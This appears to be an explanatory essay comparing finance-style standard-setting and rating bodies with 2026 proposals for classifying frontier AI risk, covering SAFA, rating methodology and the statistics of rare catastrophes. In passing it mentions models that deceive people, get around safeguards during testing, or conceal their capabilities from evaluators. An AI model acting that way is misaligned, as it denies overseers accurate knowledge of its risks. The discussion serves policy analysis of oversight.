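# Industry-Funded Standard-Setting Bodies for Classifying Frontier AI Risk

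## What industry-funded standard-setting bodies are, and the proposals for frontier AI

An industry-funded standard-setting body is a private organisation that writes the criteria for judging firms or products and takes its money from the firms it judges. Long-established examples in finance include credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers; clearing houses, which decide which firms may trade through them; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to found one themselves. These and other companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers.

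Classification means placing a model or developer in one of several ordered risk classes. A threshold is the value or finding at which a model or developer moves from one class to the next and new duties apply. For instance, a developer might have to submit a model for outside review once the model scores above a set mark on a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyber attack. The participants are the firms that a standard-setting body admits and that accept its rules. In some markets a firm must join the body to do business, while in others membership is only a credential. The supervisor is the government agency that approves the body's rules and can overrule it. Some bodies have no supervisor, and the people proposing a body for AI have disagreed about whether it needs one.

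### Three models from finance

A credit rating agency studies the finances of borrowers, such as companies and governments, and grades them and their securities by how likely they are to fail to pay. S&P Global, one of the largest agencies, uses grades from AAA for the safest borrowers down to D for those already in default. An agency cannot stop anyone from borrowing, but its grades matter because other people attach consequences to them. A pension fund, for example, may bar its managers from buying bonds below a certain grade. The borrower usually pays for its own grade, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. An AI body that worked this way would publish a risk class for each model and leave governments, insurers and customers to decide how to act on it.

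A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the buyer and seller in every trade. Each side deals only with the clearing house, which must complete the trade even if the other side goes bankrupt. Because it would bear the loss, it sets financial and operational conditions for membership, collects collateral against each member's trades and can expel a member that falls short. All members also pay into a default fund, which covers any loss that remains when a failed member's collateral runs out. A reckless member can therefore cost its competitors money, so they have reason to want strict entry conditions. An equivalent body for AI would require its members to pay for one another's accidents.

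A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes and enforces rules for its own industry, in US finance under a government agency. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes the American system, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has governed securities markets through SROs since 1934. Brokerage firms must belong to one of these SROs, FINRA, in order to trade securities, and more than 3,000 do. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA's staff examine members and investigate suspected violations, and they can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it permanently. A sanctioned firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA also licenses securities professionals and monitors each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing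 (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

FINRA also has a small classifying role, and its record there is a warning that an industry-funded body may not use its power to classify a paying member as dangerous. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year it had this power, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). From public records of complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, SLCG counted at least 13 brokerages that should have had the label. SLCG advises firms in securities litigation, so it is not a disinterested judge, and one year is a short trial.

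### Why the industry would pay

A regulator funded by the companies it oversees may come to serve them instead of the public, which is known as capture. The case for industry funding therefore has to rest on what public funding has failed to provide. Testing a frontier model requires specialists whom developers also want to hire, as well as a great deal of computing power. Hassabis gave these two reasons for arguing that most of the funding should come from industry. Thomas adds that government rules on hiring and salaries keep such specialists out of public agencies, and that fees from developers would spare the body from asking Congress for funds every year.

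The recent history of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, lends this some support. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn also reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic, which is a problem in a field where most of the experts work for developers. But this turnover reflects political infighting more than thin budgets. A levy (a compulsory charge set by formula) would do little to prevent it if the private body answered to an equally unstable supervisor.

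The last argument for industry funding is speed. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them; a full rewrite of a rule often takes a few months. Thomas is right that this is faster than legislation, but the speed comes from the procedure and would remain if the money came from elsewhere. Industry funding doesn't guarantee higher pay either, because a public agency financed by levies could still have to follow government pay scales. By itself, industry funding provides only more money and freedom from annual budget votes. Kahn also thought the White House would probably welcome a body that cost taxpayers nothing.

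### From the April article to the June papers

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, published his proposal on the legal website Lawfare on 29 April 2026. He argued that competition was putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new releases, saying it made little sense to bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing before release. Thomas wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency and to require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an SRO. Because all of them would have to join, none would fall behind a less careful rival, and they could agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

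He also outlined how a threshold would work. If a model scored above a defined mark on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the danger or withhold the model. If the developer released it anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law, and the supervising agency could go to court if the SRO failed to act.

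President Trump chose a much lighter arrangement, with the government itself as reviewer. He had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). The version he signed on 2 June cut the review window from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design this voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Officials also had 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process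 for deciding which models it covers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

That left open what should happen when a review went badly, and in June the developers gave different answers. OpenAI's came first, on the day of the signing, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* later summarized this blueprint as a call for a durable American framework and a stronger CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's design cannot block a release. Eight days after the signing, Anthropic published its own framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic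 based its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The government would be able to stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Google's proposal, published on 25 June, was the closest to the model used in finance. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) has a chapter on building an independent regulatory organisation for frontier AI with government oversight, which Google named the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, said it would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits" (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Industry would fund FARO, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include both independent members and industry representatives, according to Tech Policy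 Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Most of what Hassabis asked for three weeks later was already Google's policy position.

### What Hassabis asked for

An episode between the two Google proposals made developers keener on fixed rules. In June the government used an export-control order to restrict Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the affair "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

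In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a phased plan for a standard-setting body modelled on FINRA. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its maker would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published its models openly. Models from start-ups and universities that scored below the thresholds would be exempt. The plan would encourage but not require Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research.

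Testing would be voluntary at first. Developers would share models with the body up to 30 days before release, the same window as in Trump's order. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. Initially it would write the tests in consultation with developers, but later it should build its own and keep them secret so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Hassabis suggested revising the tests every quarter to begin with.

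The procedure would become mandatory once it had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market. If matters became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

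The weak point in this design is the move from voluntary to mandatory standards, for which Hassabis named no date, no test of robustness and no person to make the decision. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that he accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but demanded "a clear and precise roadmap" out of it, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Kahn noted that even the mandatory phase would leave a gap. It would set a condition on American sales, which would not affect a government that builds a model only for its own military. Hassabis's proposal combines the rule-writing of an SRO with some of the sorting done by a rating agency, but it includes nothing like a default fund, so no developer would pay for another's failure.

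Rivals nonetheless welcomed the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the three leading developers agreed on American leadership, on the urgency of cyber and biological threats, and on limiting the rules to a small class of models. Amodei still insisted on a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day.

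### The federal plan stalls

Accounts of the administration's response come largely from unnamed sources. In the same week as Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The reporters' sources could not say what tests the regulator would run, how it would raise money or what the SEC would do. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

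In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models. Accounts of why the plan stalled differ, though they could both be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

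### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the Frontier Model Forum

On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, adds details from unnamed people. They gave the provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They also said the body would operate without government oversight, which is the largest departure from Hassabis's essay.

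According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers must carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the growing task and wanted tests beyond those it already ran, but nobody had decided how to divide the work between the two bodies. Stan notes that the reports did not cover the plan's enforcement powers either.

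People under discussion for the senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others under discussion had not been formally approached.

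The three companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft. The Forum's *Our purpose* described it at the outset as a vehicle for "cross-organizational discussions and actions" on safety. By April 2026, according to Thomas, every major frontier developer except Musk's xAI belonged to it, and it coordinated risk management among its members. Companies use the Forum to compare methods, whereas SAFA would decide which models need assessment and who is fit to audit them, and might carry out assessments itself. Outsiders could look at SAFA's decisions and ask whether a given developer had complied.

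Legally, however, SAFA would differ less from the Forum than its new name suggests. According to Thomas, the Forum was not a true SRO because it lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The reported plan for SAFA includes none of these. Its initial reach could even be narrower than the Forum's, since 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments, though they might be later if their models crossed the thresholds. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new body.

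Without a statute, the plan is also open to a charge of collusion that FINRA escapes. On 12 September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. The next day Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under cover of safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied to Amodei that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Three competitors that agree among themselves on conditions for releasing products are far more vulnerable to the charge than brokers whom Congress has ordered to join one body.

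### The position in early December 2026

At a White House meeting in late September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on the responsibilities of frontier developers, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Its recommendations are due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that he wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. Incident reporting is one of SAFA's planned tasks, so a federal rule could displace part of SAFA's work or give it legal backing.

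It is unclear whether SAFA exists yet. A news aggregator claimed in October that the companies had formally launched it, but no known statement by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic confirms this, and the launch window that The Information's sources gave was still open at the start of December. SAFA is most safely described as a plan in progress. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but almost every detail of the design remains unconfirmed.

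Other governments are already acting. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections, with a new public regulator and significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It had not yet set the thresholds for which companies would be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which developers promise some independent testing and early warnings. Google and the American government did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

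Executives from all three companies attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles for AI in London on 4 December. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not intend them as the basis of a regulatory system. Hassabis, one of the supporters, stopped running Google's AI work in August to become chair of Google DeepMind and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If the companies keep to their reported timetable, they may have to settle SAFA's rules before they know whether the Force will recommend a federal supervisor for it.

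## How rating agencies sort risk into categories

Credit rating agencies have spent more than a century using large, messy bodies of evidence to sort companies into a few ordered classes. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same task from its first day. Most of the agencies' procedure would transfer easily to AI. Their method of checking whether the classes mean anything is harder to transfer because it depends on counting failures.

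### From request to published grade

Most ratings begin when a company or government that wants to borrow by selling bonds (the issuer) requests one. The issuer signs a contract, agrees to a fee and gives the agency its accounts and forecasts, often with plans it has not made public. A lead analyst meets the managers and applies the agency's published methodology for that type of issuer.

For an ordinary company, S&P's methodology starts with two scores, each from 1 to 6. The first measures business risk, which covers the company's industry, the countries where it operates and its position against competitors. The second measures financial risk, chiefly how much the company owes compared with what it earns. A grid converts the two scores into a provisional grade. A company with a "satisfactory" business and debts of 2.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation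 starts at about BBB or BBB-. If its debts grow to 3.5 times earnings, it starts at BB+. The analyst then adjusts the grade for factors outside the grid, such as the quality of management or the chance that a parent company would rescue it.

The analyst proposes a grade, and a committee of analysts questions the proposal and votes on it, so that no issuer can get a better grade by winning over one person. The agency tells the issuer the result shortly before publication. The issuer can correct errors of fact and can appeal if it has new information. It can often keep a first rating private, but it cannot veto a change to an existing public rating.

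After publication, the analysts keep watching the issuer and review the grade at least once a year. They can attach an outlook, which indicates the likely direction over the next year or two, or announce a formal review when a change may be close. Any upgrade or downgrade goes back to a committee. This surveillance works best on companies that weaken slowly. In autumn 2026, S&P Global Ratings (2026) cut Paraguay's Ueno Bank from BB straight to default after the central bank intervened.

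A frontier model's risk class can also change suddenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new methods of attack, or better software built around a model, can raise the risk while the model stays the same. An annual review would miss such a change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) therefore wants assessors to repeat the classification at defined points throughout a system's life.

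### The scale and the default tables

S&P's main grades, from highest to lowest, are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D. Plus and minus signs divide the grades from AA to CCC into smaller steps called notches. BBB- is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and BB+, one notch below it, is the highest "speculative grade", or junk, rating.

To check its grades, S&P takes every company that held a given grade on 1 January and counts how many defaulted by 31 December. The table gives averages for 1981 to 2024 from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers 3,556 defaults.

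| Grade on 1 January | Same grade a year later | Defaulted within the year | Default rate in the worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 87.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 87.7% | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 89.4% | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 87.3% | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 78.9% | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 75.2% | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC to C | 45.1% | 26.12% | 49.46% |

The average default rate rises at every step down the scale, which is good evidence that the grades rank companies in the right order, but a grade doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of default. In 2007, 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted, compared with 10.87% in 2009. A pension fund that took B to mean "about a 3% chance of default" would have been badly wrong in both years.

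S&P uses a Gini ratio to measure how well its grades rank companies by risk of default. A score of 100% means that every company that defaulted had a lower grade than every company that survived, and a random ranking would score about zero. The average is 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven, so the grades rank companies less accurately over longer periods. The grades also miss some failures. Silicon Valley Bank had a grade of BBB+ a year before it failed in March 2023.

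Defaults are rare among the better grades, so agencies also publish migration matrices. Each row covers the companies that began the year in one grade and shows the share that ended it in each grade. In an average year, 87.3% of BBB companies keep their grade and about 3.1% rise to A or higher. Another 3.7% fall below investment grade without defaulting, about 26 times the 0.14% that default.

The remaining 5.7% no longer have a rating by the end of the year, a figure that rises to 15% for the lowest grades. S&P continues to count defaults among these companies, and six of the 145 defaulters in 2024 were formerly rated companies that had no rating when the year began. An AI body with voluntary membership would need to do the same for developers that leave. Otherwise a developer could leave shortly before its class worsened, making the body's published record look better.

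A rating agency's record with one kind of product doesn't carry over to another. According to S&P Global, 0.34% of AAA companies default within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA structured finance (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages), about ten times the rate for the same grade. Much of the gap dates from the 2008 crash. Before then, agencies had given generous grades to new products whose sellers paid for the ratings, and frontier AI would be an even newer kind of product.

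### How private grades became public thresholds

Ratings began as opinions sold to investors, but American bank regulators wrote them into banking rules during the Depression. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them carry bonds rated BBB or better in their accounts at cost, but required them to write lower-rated bonds down to the market price. In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying securities classed as speculative in "recognized rating manuals", which private publishers produced for their subscribers.

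In 1975 the SEC wrote ratings into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. The less risky a broker's bonds, the less capital it needed. A broker could have found a firm willing to call its bonds safe, so the SEC counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the label. For three decades the SEC published no clear criteria for earning it, which hindered new agencies, until Congress set out a registration procedure in 2006.

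After the rating agencies' failures in the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. A national bank must now determine that a borrower has "adequate capacity" to pay. It can still consult a rating, but it can't rely on the rating alone. The new standard is less vulnerable to a rating agency's mistakes, but it is also vaguer, so two banks can assess the same bond and disagree.

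Dodd-Frank applied only to federal rules. State insurance regulators still use ratings, as do many foreign bank regulators and private contracts. Even an act of Congress only partly reversed the dependence that had built up over 75 years. A government that plans to write an AI body's classes into law should expect them to be hard to remove. It would be safer for the law to treat a class as evidence that the supervisor must consider, at least until the body has a track record.

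### The cliff at the line

When many rules and contracts use the same rating threshold, a one-notch downgrade across it can have consequences far out of proportion to the change in risk, which is known as the cliff effect. A company that falls from BBB- to BB+ may be only slightly weaker than before, but funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds have to sell its bonds, which also drop out of the indices that other funds track. Under its loan contracts, the company may have to post more collateral or repay immediately, so the downgrade itself can help cause a default.

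A rating agency has a strong reason to delay a downgrade if it fears the downgrade will bankrupt the company. Enron, the American energy company, is the best-known case. A fall below investment grade would have made billions of dollars of its debt repayable early, and the agencies knew it. During November 2001, Enron and its bankers pleaded with the agencies to hold off while a rival considered buying the company. A senior executive at Citigroup, one of the lenders, asked a Treasury official whether he might call the agencies, and the official declined. The agencies kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November, four days before it filed for bankruptcy, which was too late for the grade to be much use as a warning.

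Companies below the line also have an incentive to cross it. Agencies call a company that climbs to BBB- a "rising star", and S&P Global Ratings (2026) counted 19 by mid-2026. The drugmaker Teva crossed because S&P expected it to reduce its debts. QazaqGaz, the Kazakh state gas company, crossed after S&P upgraded Kazakhstan. Both companies gained similar benefits, although only Teva's upgrade was based on its own finances.

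Hassabis's proposal would create a similar cliff at its threshold for "Frontier-class" models. Developers would want their models to fall just below it, where they would be exempt, and would press the assessor hardest over models whose scores were least clear. Several thresholds, each adding a modest duty, would lower the stakes of any one decision. An equivalent of the rating outlook would also lower them by giving developers time to add safeguards before a model's class changed.

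### Thirty clean years and a 10% risk

An AI body could copy all of these procedures and still lack an equivalent of S&P's default table. S&P can compare its grades with thousands of defaults, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that the 2026 proposals are meant to prevent. That record is good news, but it is only weak evidence that an AI body's risk categories are accurate.

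Suppose a model has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe in each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n years is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean model-years, such as ten models in service for three years each, therefore give an upper bound of about 10% a year (more precisely, 9.5%). The true risk could be a thousand times lower than this bound, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

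Tighter bounds take a very long time to establish. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year requires about 300 clean model-years. Showing that it is as low as the 0.14% default rate of a BBB company would require more than 2,100, which would take over a century with 20 frontier models in service at once. Even this standard would be lenient, since a BBB company's default hurts its creditors but is not a catastrophe.

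The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that models fail independently. Frontier models are similar in design and training, and an attack that works on one often works on others. In the extreme case, where ten models would always fail together, three years of service by all ten would count as only three independent observations, and the upper bound would rise from 9.5% to 63%. The risk also changes from year to year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, with some runs costing under $50. Years of safe service by models without this ability are poor evidence that a model with it will be safe.

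Nobody starts from complete ignorance, so a statistician could combine the clean record with prior knowledge of how catastrophes might happen. This would give a lower figure if the prior knowledge implied a lower risk. But the figure would then depend mostly on expert judgement, and the body would have to defend that judgement.

A more modest aim would be to rank models correctly by risk without assigning probabilities, as credit agencies do with companies. A ranking would be enough to decide which models need the closest examination. But testing whether the ranking is correct still requires failures. The Gini ratio compares companies that defaulted with companies that did not, so it cannot be calculated if none have defaulted.

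### What could stand in for the missing record

Raters could instead track harms smaller than catastrophes, which happen often enough to count. The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. But a widely used model will produce more incidents than an obscure one, whatever their relative safety, so the counts would need adjusting for use. They would also include only reported incidents, and the data are patchy even for familiar problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. Small harms and catastrophes may also have different causes, which is a more serious problem. For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice every day may not help someone build a weapon.

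Near misses, such as a model that gets around a safeguard during a test before anyone stops it, are closer to the events that matter. Much like credit downgrades, they would show movement towards failure among models that haven't failed. But they come to light only when somebody looks for them. A developer with a large monitoring team will report more near misses than a careless rival, so a body that only counted them would punish the careful developer. To avoid this, it would have to count monitoring in a developer's favour or inspect all developers to the same standard.

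A major advantage of capability evaluations is that they can be done before release, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to use a dangerous ability or how bad the result would be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, often leave implicit how test results translate into likelihood and severity. A model may also conceal what it can do, a problem credit analysts don't face when they measure a debt ratio.

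Expert forecasts could supply the missing step. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, by SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, makes the case with an imagined argument between two people. One thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a certain attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and finds it acceptable. They disagree about what level of risk to accept, and no capability evaluation can settle that. SaferAI wants developers to state first how much risk they will tolerate, as a probability multiplied by a severity, and then work out which safeguards keep each level of capability within that limit.

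SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Engineers' early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but publishing them let outsiders correct them, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because nuclear engineers could calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, for which they had data, and AI has few parts of that kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts numerical estimates where modelling is possible, but warns that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large. For those risks, it recommends working through scenarios and stating the level of risk plainly.

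A body could use these substitutes together and also start building its own record. For each class, it might publish a forecast of events that are certain to occur within a year or two, such as the share of models in which outside testers will find a serious way around the safeguards. If models in the safer class failed such tests as often as the rest, everyone would learn early that the classes were meaningless. Even accurate forecasts would not show whether the classes predict a catastrophe.

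### Ratings that developers do not pay for

Two non-profits already grade AI developers without charging them. Both grade the developer's practices and leave the danger of any particular model aside.

SaferAI's first ratings ran from 0 to 5, and every developer scored well below 4, the mark for strong risk management. It later moved to a percentage scale with 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported. The fullest account is by Stelling and colleagues, who scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers using criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the first scores, and two others reviewed them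 all for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so it would be fairly easy to make up much of the shortfall. The exception is risk analysis, which includes setting and justifying thresholds. Combining the best of every framework would yield only 28% there, compared with 75% for governance. A classifying body could therefore borrow much of its management structure from the developers, but very little of its method for setting boundaries between risk categories.

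Numerical limits on tolerable risk are especially rare. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet built on SaferAI's criteria, four of five developers scored 0% on whether they state their risk tolerance entirely in numbers. The fifth, xAI, scored 50%. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI nevertheless released Grok 4 without the safety document its draft framework had promised. Their scores measure written commitments, and a developer can score well for having thresholds even if it sets them too high to matter.

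The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains that range from current harms to plans for preventing human extinction. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade from A+ to F in the domains they knew. The experts graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

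| Developer | SaferAI, December 2025 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | not rated | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not rated | D | F |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | F |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its column shows a baseline rather than its current ratings. The column covers a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. According to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding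 before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic's overall grade nevertheless stayed at C+.

Averaging helps to explain why, since Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offset its D+ for existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks. Credit agencies are stricter about a fatal weakness. Under S&P's methodology, a company in serious danger of running out of cash can't be rated above B-, however good its business is. A body that classifies AI risk should use similar caps, because openness about a dangerous model doesn't make the model less dangerous.

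The institute's independence from developers' money limits its access to information. A credit analyst sees confidential accounts, while the institute relies mostly on public documents and has to assume that they are truthful. It can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, for example. Developers often publish little. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 out of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 of the 30 agents had no data from outside testing.

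Non-profits also have interests of their own. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework and then ranked it third of the 12, though it discloses the connection. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. These conflicts are milder than taking a fee from the company under review, but a developer with a poor grade could fairly raise them.

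The two index columns form a small migration matrix, which shows how unsettled such grades are. Of the eight developers in both editions, three kept their grade over about seven months, one rose and four fell. At S&P, about 81% of companies rated AA keep exactly the same notch for a full year. Eight developers are far too few for a firm comparison. The developers may have become less careful, but the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, so part of the movement could come from changes in how it graded them.

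The two raters also disagree. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, whereas the institute's index, which also counts research and conduct, has Google DeepMind well ahead. When two credit agencies disagree about a large group of companies, defaults over the next few years show which was more accurate. AI has had no comparable events that could settle the disagreement between SaferAI and the institute.

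## Which measurements could sort AI models and developers into risk classes

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade developers mainly on what they publish. A standard-setting body would also have to decide which developers its rules cover and which risk class each of their models belongs in. Coverage should depend on a measurement that is easy to make and available early, so that a company knows its duties before it starts training. To classify a model, the body should use a measurement that reflects the model's danger as closely as possible, even if it takes weeks of testing.

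### Which developers the rules cover

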